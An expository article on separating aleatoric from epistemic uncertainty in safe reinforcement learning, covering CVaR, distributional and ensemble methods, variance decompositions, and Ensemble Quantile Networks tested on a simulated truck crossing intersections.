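# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in safe reinforcement learning, and combining risk across an ensemble

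## Randomness and missing data as two sources of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase the total numerical reward it receives over time. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that could do harm in the process, such as a car that may crash while it learns to drive. Much of this work concerns only how the agent behaves after training. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) point out in *RACER* that safety during training also matters on a real vehicle, because every crash can damage the machine, requires a person to reset it, and sets the learning back.

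An agent can be unsure how an action will turn out for two reasons. Aleatoric (or "aleatory") uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, which can make the same action in the same situation end well or badly. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the agent has tried an action too few times to learn how the environment responds. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but does not remove aleatoric uncertainty. Since about 2019, researchers have built agents that estimate both, usually by combining distributional reinforcement learning with an ensemble. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole probability distribution of outcomes instead of the average. An ensemble is a group of networks, called members, that learn the same task from different data samples or starting weights. Disagreement among the members serves as a sign of missing data.

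### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes an action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may itself involve chance. The return, Z, is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

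Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A higher return is better. The value function Q(x, a) is the mean return when the agent takes action a in state x and follows its policy from then on. Agents commonly learn it through Bellman's equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

Q(x, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(X′, A′)]

Here E is the mean, and X′ and A′ are the next state and action. An agent that maximises Q treats a guaranteed return of 8 and a gamble that averages 8 as equally good. A safe agent should prefer the guaranteed return if the gamble's bad outcome is a crash.

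### Risk measures and CVaR

A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number, usually by giving bad outcomes extra weight. The most common choice in this literature is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. With 100 equally likely returns, CVaR at 0.1 is the average of the ten lowest. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case.

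Stachowicz and Levine explain why CVaR suits physical machines. The returns of these machines tend to have two peaks, a large one for normal driving and a small one, at much lower returns, for crashes. The small peak barely changes the mean, while the worst possible return is very noisy and may have no lower bound. CVaR lies between these two measures. Many papers write it as the mean of Z given that Z is at or below its α-quantile, the value that a fraction α of returns do not exceed. This works for smooth distributions, but when many returns equal the quantile, the calculation must include only enough of them to make up the fraction α.

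CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, meaning that it satisfies a set of consistency axioms from 1999. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, list them as normalisation, monotonicity, subadditivity, homogeneity and translation invariance. Restated for returns, where higher is better, they come to this:

- a certain return of zero scores zero;
- if one action never returns less than another, it cannot score lower;
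- the sum of two returns scores at least as much as the two scores added together, so spreading risk never counts against the agent;
- doubling every return doubles the score;
- adding a fixed amount to every return adds that amount to the score.

Variance fails the axiom about scaling, because doubling the returns quadruples it. As a result, an agent that scores actions by mean minus variance can refuse a gamble that could only leave it better off. A coin flip between +1 and +11 has mean 6 and variance 25, so it scores −19, and the agent chooses a certain zero instead. Value at risk, which is the α-quantile itself, fails the axiom about sums.

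### What a learned return distribution contains

The modern form of distributional reinforcement learning dates from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. They took the means out of Bellman's equation and kept the random quantities:

Z(x, a) = R + γ Z(X′, A′)

The equals sign now means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the return from the next state is 10 or −10 with equal chance. The return from the present state is then 1 + 9 = 10 or 1 − 9 = −8, with equal chance. The randomness comes from the reward, the transition to the next state, and the return from that state onward.

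All three belong to one fixed environment. The equation has no term for the possibility that the transition probabilities differ from the agent's estimates. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, applying the equation repeatedly brings any starting guess closer to a single solution, multiplying the gap by at most γ each time. That solution depends on the environment and the policy, not on the data the agent has collected. They note that Z describes the randomness of the agent's interactions, not uncertainty about the environment, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the same distinction.

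Like the equation, the fitting procedure does not account for the amount of data. A network of this kind outputs either a histogram over fixed return values, as the 2017 system C51 does, or a set of quantiles, as the later QR-DQN does. To estimate the 0.1 quantile, training penalises a sample below the estimate nine times as heavily as a sample the same distance above it, so the estimate settles where a tenth of the samples lie below it. Copying every sample a thousand times would not change the estimate, because the proportions in the data would stay the same.

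*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference between randomness and missing data with a coin. As flips accumulate, half of them heads, a Bayesian belief about the chance of heads narrows to a spike at 0.5. A distribution fitted to the same flips puts half its mass on 0 and half on 1, matching the outcomes, and stays that wide with more flips.

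### Two actions, one of them barely tried

For example, a cautious agent might have to choose between two actions. It has tried action A 10,000 times and established that A returns +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. It has tried action B three times and received +6 each time. A failure of B would return −10, but the agent has not seen one yet.

A histogram fitted to B's data puts all its mass on +6, so B's CVaR at 0.1 is +6. The worst tenth of A's returns are all failures, so its CVaR is −10. A risk-averse agent that compares these numbers picks B.

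A Bayesian calculation treats B's failure rate p as unknown and starts from a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Three successes have probability (1 − p)³, so the posterior density of p is 4(1 − p)³, with mean 1/5. In general, the mean is the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of tries plus two. With a mean of 1/5, the next try of B returns −10 with probability 0.2 and +6 with probability 0.8. Because failure has a probability above 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes are all failures, and CVaR at 0.1 is −10, the same as for A.

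| Level α | A | B, fitted histogram | B, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | +6 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | +6 | −10 |
| 0.5 | +6 | +6 | −0.4 |
| 1 (mean) | +8 | +6 | +2.8 |

With the prior, B never beats A, and above α = 0.1 it is clearly worse. Much of this result comes from the prior. If the agent had grounds to start with a prior equivalent to 98 earlier successes, three more successes would put the chance of failure just under 1%, B's CVaR at 0.1 would be about +4.4, and picking B would be sensible. The calculation also assumes that a return of −10 is possible, although none appears in B's data. Finally, the calculation pools all the candidate failure rates into one prediction before measuring risk. An agent can instead measure risk under each candidate and then again across the candidates, as SENTINEL's composite risk does, and the answer will generally differ.

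### Ensembles as a stand-in for a belief

The same idea extends to a whole environment. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) starts from a belief over the unknown transition probabilities. Drawing one environment from this belief and averaging over the randomness inside it gives one mean return, and repeating the draw gives a distribution of mean returns. The spread of that distribution is purely epistemic. As data arrive, the belief concentrates on the true environment and the spread goes to zero, even if individual returns stay just as noisy.

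Nobody can compute such a belief exactly for large neural networks. The common substitute, an ensemble, comes from *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016). A DQN, or deep Q-network, is a neural network that learns the value function. The bootstrap is a statistical method that draws n records at random with replacement from a dataset of n records, fits an estimate to the draw, and repeats. Each fit becomes a member of the ensemble.

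Resampling A's 10,000 tries gives failure rates that vary by only about 0.3 percentage points around 10%, so members trained on the resamples will agree about A. If B's three tries had been two successes and a failure, about 30% of the resamples would contain no failure and others would contain two or three, so members would differ widely about B. Random starting weights also make members differ more where data is scarce. Training brings their predictions closer together at states in the data but constrains them little elsewhere, so predictions there still depend partly on the starting weights. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), a method for learning from a fixed record of past behaviour, still treats the spread of several value functions at a state as the epistemic uncertainty there, and derives from it a range of values that the policy has to withstand.

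In the original example, however, B's three returns are identical, so every resample is identical too, and a plain bootstrap shows complete agreement that B returns +6, just as the histogram did. Osband and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that resampling has no mechanism for uncertainty that is absent from the observed data. They added to each ensemble member a second network, called a prior function, whose random weights stay fixed during training. The trainable network learns to cancel the prior function where there are data, and elsewhere the members' different prior functions make their predictions differ. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) addresses the same problem by placing the prior on the process that generates the data. This in effect fills unvisited regions with imagined observations, so uncertainty persists where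 the agent has no experience.

The original bootstrapped DQN relied on its random starting weights as the prior. Osband and colleagues found these weights sufficient in their 2016 experiments but warned that they would not be in all situations. On the Atari benchmark games, giving every ensemble member all of the data worked about as well as resampling it for each one. The members still differed because they had different starting weights and each trained on separate targets.

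An ensemble thus only approximates a Bayesian belief. The match is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise, given prior functions and suitably noisy data, but deep networks have no such guarantee. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes two ways the approximation can fail. If the training objective has a single best solution, every member converges to it and disagreement vanishes, whatever the true uncertainty. In Young's experiment, the true epistemic term stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information) while the disagreement of eight-member ensembles fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training. If many solutions fit the data equally well, which is closer to the case of an ensemble trained on one fixed dataset, the scale of the starting weights determines how much the members disagree.

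Young works out the second case exactly for linear models. The members' variance has the same pattern across inputs as the true Bayesian variance under a standard Gaussian prior, and only its overall size is arbitrary. Disagreement could therefore still rank inputs from familiar to strange, but a fixed limit on disagreement, which a safety mechanism might use, would mean little until it was calibrated.

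### Where the distinction blurs

Whether an outcome counts as random depends on what the agent observes. Suppose action A fails only on wet roads, and the agent has no way to sense water. To that agent, A appears to fail at random 10% of the time. With a moisture sensor, the agent could predict that A is safe on dry roads and fails on wet ones. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating classifiers, notes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is usually treated as pure chance but becomes a matter of missing knowledge for anyone able to measure the coin's physical state.

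The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the family of models that the designer allows. A straight line fitted to points on a curve leaves a wide scatter, and more points will not shrink it. Some researchers call that scatter aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better model would. *Position* (2025) sets out both views and concludes that the classification follows from the definition one picks, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can find structure in what looked like noise under a simpler one. In reinforcement learning, the distinction also depends on the policy, because the agent's random choices contribute to the aleatoric uncertainty, as *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) observes, and the amount changes whenever the policy does. An engineer can still use the distinction,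 but it holds only for a given set of sensors, class of models and policy.

Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty divides into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only different data can reduce. In Young's central example, the training data comes from one region only, where every label is a fair coin flip, but the question concerns a second region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. One observation from the second region reveals the bit, but no amount of data from the first gives any information about it. Similarly, in the example of the two actions, another million tries of A would teach the agent nothing about B.

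In practice, learned distributions also contain estimation error. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) fitted quantiles to data from a deterministic source. The correct distribution has no spread, but partway through training the fitted one was wide, entirely because of estimation error. When the source was random, the width combined error with real randomness, and they found the two hard to separate. The error faded with more data in that simple setting, but Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that the mixing returns whenever the network receives inputs unlike its training data. According to Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, the variance of a learned distribution does converge on the aleatoric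 part, but distributional learning alone offers no natural way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

Bellemare and colleagues showed in 2017 that their convergence guarantee for a fixed policy breaks down once the agent keeps improving its policy as it learns. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, measured the consequences on three small arcade games from the MinAtar test set. Prasad selected states where a trained network predicted a risk trade-off between the two best actions, so that neither was safer at every quantile, then restarted the simulator from each state 2,000 times per action to measure the real returns. These returns contradicted between 40% and 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs, depending on the game and the algorithm. Across all the states, the correlation between predicted and real trade-offs was close to zero. In some states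 of the game Breakout, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 runs gave the same return, but the network still predicted wide distributions.

More training did not remove the false trade-offs, which were present after 500,000 steps and still there after three million. Averaging the predictions of a five-member ensemble cut the refuted share from 95% to 57% in one game but only from 100% to 98% in another. Prasad did not test the members' disagreement, which is the quantity that the systems in this field rely on. The same kind of network did well in a corridor that Prasad built to contain real gambles of known size, where 97% of the audited states passed the test and the correlation was 0.92. The games seem to offer very little real trade-off in risk between good actions, and the false trade-offs were artefacts of training.

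Distributional learning aims to capture aleatoric uncertainty, but whether a trained network's outputs do so needs checking case by case.

### Why the remedies differ

If the agent keeps collecting data on actions A and B, another 10,000 tries of A will leave its worst tenth of outcomes at −10, but the risk estimate for B can change a great deal. Nine successes without a failure bring B's estimated chance of failure below 10%, and 98 bring it down to 1%, which raises B's CVaR at 0.1 to +4.4. If B is actually a bad action, a failure will probably occur well before the 98th try.

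The risk in A falls only if the agent chooses something else or its designers change the situation, for instance by adding a better sensor. The agent can reduce the risk in B by practising where failure does little harm, such as in a simulator. Until then, it can use a fallback policy, which is a simple, cautious behaviour for when its uncertainty exceeds a limit. An agent that mistakes B's risk for randomness will avoid B permanently and may lose a sound option.

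The reverse mistake is to treat randomness as missing data. Mavrin and colleagues tested an agent on ten slot machines, the best of which had the steadiest payouts. To encourage the agent to try machines it had not yet learned about, they gave it a bonus for choosing those with a wide learned distribution. Estimation error soon disappeared from all ten distributions but the randomness remained, so the bonus kept steering the agent towards the nine noisy and inferior machines.

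Clements and colleagues ran a test more relevant to safety, in which an agent crosses a small grid to a goal beside a cliff. The short route runs along the ledge, where a gust of wind knocks the agent off with probability 5%, and has a mean return of 4.8. The long route always returns 4. Their agent penalized actions for their aleatoric uncertainty and used epistemic uncertainty to decide what to explore. One version measured randomness by the raw spread of the learned quantiles, which overestimated it. This version found the safe route more slowly and fell more often over 30 training runs than a version that split the variance into two parts.

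Exploring unfamiliar states does little harm in a game that can be restarted, but it could cause serious damage with a real car, so Stachowicz and Levine have their vehicle avoid epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty. They regard missing data as the larger cause of catastrophic failures during training, and randomness as the larger cause once the policy has settled. Eriksson and colleagues likewise describe epistemic risk as vanishing while the agent learns about its environment, whereas aleatoric risk persists even when the agent's model is correct. An agent that guards only against randomness is therefore most exposed at the start of training, when it has the least experience. Guarding only against missing data would leave it exposed to chance for as long as it operates.

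## Ensemble Quantile Networks: separate limits on each uncertainty

To treat randomness and missing data differently, an agent needs a separate estimate of the uncertainty each causes. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) gave a simulated truck both estimates and set a limit on each. The truck switches to a fallback policy when either estimate exceeds its limit. Both estimates are variances, and they come from a rule that splits the variance of an ensemble's predictions into two parts. Researchers have applied this rule in two ways, which can give different answers for the same ensemble.

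### Splitting the variance by member or by quantile

The rule is the law of total variance. If Z is the return and G is a way of sorting the predicted returns into groups, then

Var(Z) = Var(E[Z | G]) + E[Var(Z | G)]

The first term is the variance of the group means, and the second is the average variance inside the groups. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) calls them the between-group and within-group variance.

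*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) treats each network's predictions as one group. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, so each draw of the weights gives a different network. In an ensemble, each member takes the place of one draw. If the members' means differ, the agent does not know the mean return, so the variance of the means counts as epistemic. The average variance within the members counts as aleatoric. A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), gives this version for ensembles that predict a number.

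Clements and colleagues grouped the predictions by quantile instead. One group holds every member's estimate of the 0.1 quantile, another holds their estimates of the 0.2 quantile, and so on. Variance within a group reflects disagreement among members about the same quantile, so the average of this variance across groups counts as epistemic. For the aleatoric part, they averaged each quantile over the members and took the variance across those averages.

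Suppose an ensemble has two members. Member 1 predicts a return of −1 or +1 and member 2 predicts −3 or +3, all equally likely.

| | Lower value | Upper value | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 2 | −3 | +3 | 0 | 9 |
| Average of the members | −2 | +2 | 0 | 4 |
| Variance across the members | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

The total variance of the four values is (1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/4 = 5. Splitting by member gives an aleatoric part of (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and an epistemic part of 0, because both members have the same mean. Splitting by quantile gives an aleatoric part of 4 (the variance of −2 and +2) and an epistemic part of 1.

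The two splits differ because the members disagree about how widely the returns spread. In general, the total variance is the sum of three terms: the variance of the members' means (here 0), the variance of the averaged quantiles (here 4), and a remainder (here 1). The remainder is part of the aleatoric term in Depeweg's split and the epistemic term in Clements's. It is zero if the members differ only by a constant shift, in which case the splits agree, and positive otherwise. For example, if member 1 predicts 0 or 2 and member 2 predicts 4 or 6, the total variance is again 5, and both splits give 1 aleatoric and 4 epistemic.

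Statisticians know this effect from other models. Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, show that the model and data determine the total variance of a prediction, but the terms of its expansion can depend on the order in which one conditions on the unknowns. In their example of a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, reversing the order moves the whole contribution of parameter uncertainty from one term to another.

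There are arguments for both splits. If the agent learned which of the two members in the table is right, the variance of its returns would be either 1 or 9. These average 5, so on average learning would not reduce the variance. The split by member describes this correctly, with an aleatoric part of 5 and an epistemic part of 0. The split by quantile gives an aleatoric part of 4, which is the variance of a forecast of −2 or +2 that neither member makes. But an epistemic part of 0 hides the fact that the agent lacks knowledge that more data would supply. It cannot tell whether its bad outcome is −1 or −3, which could be the difference between minor damage and a crash.

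The zero also depends on measuring uncertainty by variance. Depeweg and colleagues proposed a second split based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. The ensemble's combined forecast of four equally likely returns has an entropy of 2 bits, and each member's forecast has 1 bit. The difference of 1 bit is the epistemic part, which is positive because a single observed return would show which member is right. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* proves that the entropy and variance splits are instances of one generalised law of total variance, with different measures of distance.

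Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy version on active learning, in which the learner chooses which data point to label next. On two of three toy problems, a learner that chose by epistemic uncertainty predicted new data better than one that chose by total uncertainty. On the third, the two performed about equally because epistemic and total uncertainty followed a similar pattern.

### Estimating both parts with two networks

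Clements and colleagues used the split by quantile in an agent called the uncertainty-aware DQN (UA-DQN). Its main network learns quantiles of the return as QR-DQN does. Two auxiliary networks, A and B, serve only to measure uncertainty. The epistemic estimate is half the average squared difference between A's and B's values for the same quantile. The aleatoric estimate is the covariance between A's quantiles and B's. The networks' independent errors cancel on average in the covariance, which leaves the spread that both learned from the data.

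For the two members in the table, the formulas give an epistemic estimate of 2 and an aleatoric estimate of 3, instead of 1 and 4. An estimate from one pair of networks is noisy but correct on average. If A and B are drawn independently from a belief that gives the two members equal probability, they are the same member half the time. When they are the same, the epistemic estimate is 0 and the aleatoric estimate is 1 or 9. Averaged over all four possible pairs, the estimates are 1 and 4.

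The same reasoning shows why the variance of a single network's quantiles overstates randomness as Clements and colleagues define it. In the example, that variance is either 1 or 9, so it averages 5 instead of 4. Under Depeweg's definition, 5 is correct, so whether the single-network estimate is biased depends on which definition is used.

UA-DQN has only two networks, so it relies on averaging over many quantiles to reduce the noise. This works if a network's errors at different quantiles are unrelated. If both networks overestimate every quantile, the agent will probably underestimate its epistemic uncertainty. In a small regression test, networks with 10 neurons per hidden layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor estimates. Networks with 100 neurons per layer gave estimates close to those from an ensemble of 20.

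UA-DQN explores using Thompson sampling: it draws a random value for each action from a normal distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. The centre of each distribution is the action's mean return minus λ times its aleatoric standard deviation, and the variance is β times its epistemic variance. For an action with mean return 0, aleatoric variance 4 and epistemic variance 1, setting λ to 0.5 and β to 0.2 gives a distribution with centre −1 and variance 0.2. An unfamiliar action has a wider distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and the agent tries it.

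The cautious agents in the cliff test had λ = 0.5, but for the five MinAtar games Clements and colleagues set λ to 0, which removed the penalty for randomness. Over ten training runs, this version scored significantly higher than DQN, QR-DQN and bootstrapped DQN. Even at the end of training, 10–20% of its actions were exploratory. These results therefore support using epistemic uncertainty for exploration, but they do not test the penalty for randomness.

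UA-DQN's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is also incomplete. Both auxiliary networks train on the same targets from the main network. They can make similar predictions for a state because both have learned its target well, even if that target depends on a later state that the agent has barely visited. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only this "one-step" uncertainty, but consider it useful for finding rarely tried actions.

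### Using the split to choose what to relearn

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead use the split by quantile to decide which past experiences an agent should learn from again. Deep reinforcement learning agents usually store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. A popular method, prioritized experience replay, favours experiences that the agent predicted badly. But if a reward is random, the agent will keep predicting it badly however much it learns, so it will keep replaying noise.

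Their replacement, Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay, gives each stored experience the priority

½ log(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance)

This is the information that one new sample gives about an unknown mean when the belief and the noise are both normal. With an epistemic variance of 4, the priority is 0.80 if the aleatoric variance is 1 but only 0.11 if it is 16, because the agent learns little from a noisy sample. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone did not work well in practice. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also add to the epistemic part the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and its training target. This term catches some of the cases where the members agree but are all wrong.

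The first test used five slot machines with the same average payout but different amounts of noise. Replay by prediction error sampled the noisiest machines too often and estimated the averages less accurately. The new priority did about as well as an ideal rule that used the true error of each estimate. On 57 Atari games, a ten-member ensemble with the new priority had a significantly higher median score than QR-DQN or standard prioritized replay. It also beat the same ensemble with replay by prediction error, which suggests that the improvement came from the priority, not the ensemble. The Atari results come from only three runs per game, and the method did worse on some games, such as Breakout. The experiments tested learning speed and score, but not safety.

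### How Ensemble Quantile Networks measure and limit uncertainty

Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN) combine two earlier methods. The distributional part is the implicit quantile network (IQN), from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Unlike QR-DQN, which outputs a fixed list of quantiles, IQN takes the state and a quantile level τ as inputs and outputs the return at that level. Averaging the output over random values of τ between 0 and 1 gives the mean return. Drawing τ between 0 and α instead gives CVaR at α, so the same network can support neutral or cautious choices. Hoel and colleagues used 32 samples of τ.

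The other part is the ensemble with random prior functions of Osband and colleagues. Each of EQN's ten members adds the outputs of two networks with the same structure:

member's prediction = trainable network + β × fixed random network

The factor β sets the influence of the prior and is unrelated to the β in UA-DQN. Without the fixed networks, members that have not yet received any reward may all learn to predict zero, even at states they have never visited. In the later *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weng (2023) designs the priors to differ as much as possible and reports better results than with random priors on classic control and exploration tasks.

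Each new experience enters each member's replay buffer with probability 0.5, so the members learn from different samples. Each member also computes its own training targets. Osband and colleagues show why separate targets matter with an example in which one state always leads to a second, with no reward in between. Ignoring the discount, the two states have equal values, so an agent that is unsure about the second should be equally unsure about the first. If the agent fits the first state's value by squared error to independent draws from its belief about the second, the estimate settles on the mean and the uncertainty disappears. In an ensemble with separate targets, each member copies its own value for the second state to the first, so the members disagree as much about the first state as about the second. EQN's uncertainty about a state can therefore reflect missing data several steps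 ahead, which UA-DQN's shared targets prevent.

During training, EQN picks one member at random at the start of each episode and follows that member's policy throughout. After training, it picks the action with the highest mean return across all members, and then checks two conditions:

- the variance across quantiles, after averaging each quantile over the members, must be below σₐ² (the aleatoric limit);
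- the variance across members, after averaging each member's quantiles into a mean return, must be below σₑ² (the epistemic limit).

If either condition fails, the fallback policy takes over.

EQN takes its aleatoric check from the split by quantile and its epistemic check from the split by member. Together, the checks leave out part of the total variance, which each full split assigns to one of the two uncertainties. If one member predicts −1 or +1 and another predicts −3 or +3, EQN measures an aleatoric variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 0, although the total variance is 5. The missing 1 comes from the members' disagreement about spread.

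The gap can be much larger with ten members. Suppose nine predict a certain return of 0 and the tenth predicts −10 or +10 with equal chance. The total variance is 10, but EQN computes an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 0. Both pass the moderate limits that Hoel and colleagues tested (σₐ = 1.5 and σₑ = 1.0, or variances of 2.25 and 1). This case is artificial because the tenth member's good and bad outcomes balance exactly, whereas a crash usually lowers the mean as well. If nine members predict a certain +10 and the tenth gives equal chances to +10 and −10, the variance of the means is 9, which correctly fails the epistemic check. The missing term therefore matters most when a rare loss and a rare gain offset each other. Hoel and colleagues do not discuss it.

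Other agents combine the two uncertainties in a weighted sum. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, argue that such a sum makes an exploring agent take too many risks. Learning reduces only the epistemic uncertainty, so adding separate estimates of the two understates their combined effect. Their agent learns a single return distribution whose parameters reflect its belief, and picks actions by mean minus variance. It earned more reward than three other agents on two Atari games and a highway simulator. One of those agents used a weighted sum but also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding the uncertainties. EQN avoids the sum but requires setting two limits.

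### A truck at intersections with a blocked view

Hoel and colleagues tested EQN in a traffic simulator. A truck 12 metres long approaches an intersection from 200 metres away and has to give way to crossing cars, some of them hidden behind objects. Each second, the agent driving the truck chooses to stop, keep its speed or go. It receives +10 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −10 whenever the truck comes too close to another vehicle. The simulated cars do not brake for the truck, so there are more collisions than there would be in real traffic, which makes differences between agents easier to see. Aleatoric uncertainty is high because a hidden car may be coming and a visible car may turn. Hoel and colleagues trained each type of agent five times and tested every trained agent on the same 1,000 episodes.

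Hoel and colleagues compared agents without an ensemble in sparse traffic. A single IQN that maximised the mean return drove through at full speed unless it detected a car. It collided in 10.8% of episodes and took 15.8 seconds to cross on average, almost the same as an ordinary DQN. When they trained IQN to maximise CVaR at 0.5, it slowed down near the blocked area so that it could still stop. Collisions fell to 0.1%, while the average crossing time rose to 24.0 seconds. Both versions had learned that a collision was possible, with a probability below 10% in the case they examined, but the CVaR version gave that part of the distribution more weight.

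In dense traffic they also tested the ensembles and the limits. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Agent | Limits after training | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| IQN, trained on the mean | none | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| IQN, trained on CVaR at 0.1 | none | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| IQN, trained on the mean | σₐ = 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| IQN, trained on the mean | σₐ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
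| EQN | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | σₐ = 2.0 | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| EQN | σₐ = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | σₐ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | σₐ = 1.5 and σₑ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

In one episode, the aleatoric limit prevented a collision. A car had slowed down behind a turning car, and IQN treated the low speed as a sign that this car would turn too. Going ahead had the best mean return but a small chance of a collision, and the variance of the predicted returns was 12.0. Any limit below 12.0 made the truck wait.

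With the aleatoric limit alone, EQN eliminated collisions only at a strict setting, which more than doubled the crossing time from 32.0 to 71.1 seconds. With moderate limits on both uncertainties, it also eliminated collisions, with a crossing time of 48.9 seconds. Adding the epistemic limit to the setting σₐ = 1.5 lengthened the crossing by 1.7 seconds and removed the last 0.3% of collisions. Some dangerous situations are rare even in familiar traffic, and Hoel and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members' estimates still differ in these situations because the training data included so few of them.

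The evidence for this last step is weak, because 0.3% is three collisions per 1,000 episodes and the paper's table has only one combination of both limits. Zero collisions in 1,000 episodes is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and testing five agents on the same episodes adds less information than five independent tests would. The ensemble was not always better in familiar traffic. A single IQN with σₐ = 2.0 had 0.2% collisions at 39.2 seconds, while EQN with σₐ = 1.5 was slower and slightly less safe. The case for an ensemble is stronger in situations that the agent did not meet in training.

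### Cars faster than any in training

Hoel and colleagues created such situations by raising the maximum speed of the crossing cars in steps from 15 metres per second, the highest value in training, to 25. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the results. Without an epistemic limit, collisions became much more frequent as the cars got faster. In one episode, a car approached at 23 metres per second and the truck pulled out in front of it. With the limit, the members' disagreement triggered the fallback and the truck waited. A strict enough limit kept collisions from rising with speed, but the truck ran out of time in more episodes.

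With too few members or too small a β, the members' predictions for fast cars were too similar and the limit missed dangerous decisions. Too large a β makes it hard for the trainable network to compensate for the fixed one. These settings had much less effect in familiar traffic, so good results there do not show that an agent will recognise unfamiliar situations. The right values depend on the size of the rewards. Since β partly determines how much the members disagree away from the data, a value of σₑ that works for one ensemble may not work for another. Young describes this calibration problem for ensembles in general.

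The fallback policy stops the truck if it can still stop before the intersection. Otherwise it keeps the agent's chosen action, because a truck that halts in the middle of the intersection may cause a collision. At 15 metres per second and a maximum braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop. If the agent first becomes uncertain within that distance of the intersection, detecting the uncertainty does not help. Hoel and colleagues expect that a real vehicle would need a more advanced fallback and probably a separate safety layer. EQN could reduce how often that layer has to intervene.

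EQN is also slow to train. On a standard desktop computer, training took 12 hours for DQN, 24 for IQN, 72 for the ensemble with prior functions and 96 for EQN, though Hoel and colleagues had not optimised the code for speed. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues reduced the computation for their own agent by having all ten ensemble members share lower layers, with a separate output for each. In Pong, an iteration on a graphics processor took 20.7 seconds with the ensemble and 18.5 seconds without it.

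### Why α should not change after training

An engineer can adjust EQN's limits after training, but Hoel and colleagues warn against doing the same with the CVaR level α. In 2019, Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll trained an IQN on the mean return, lowered α afterwards, and reported fewer collisions at an intersection. Hoel and colleagues use a two-step decision problem to show that this procedure can also lead to bad choices.

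The following returns reproduce the choices in their example. In the first state, the agent can stop for a certain return of 0 or continue to a second state. There it can accept a certain return of 1 or take a gamble that gives −1 or +5 with equal chance. The gamble has a mean of 2, so an agent trained on the mean continues and then gambles. At α = 0.5 the gamble's CVaR is −1, so a cautious agent should continue and accept the certain 1.

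Suppose the agent trains on the mean and lowers α to 0.5 afterwards. The returns it learned for continuing are those of gambling in the second state, so continuing has a CVaR of −1. That is worse than the 0 it gets by stopping, so it stops. It gives up a certain return of 1 to avoid a gamble it would have refused anyway. With these payoffs, the mistake occurs whenever α is below 0.6, as in the paper's example. An agent that trains with the lower α from the start learns the returns of its own cautious policy and avoids this mistake.

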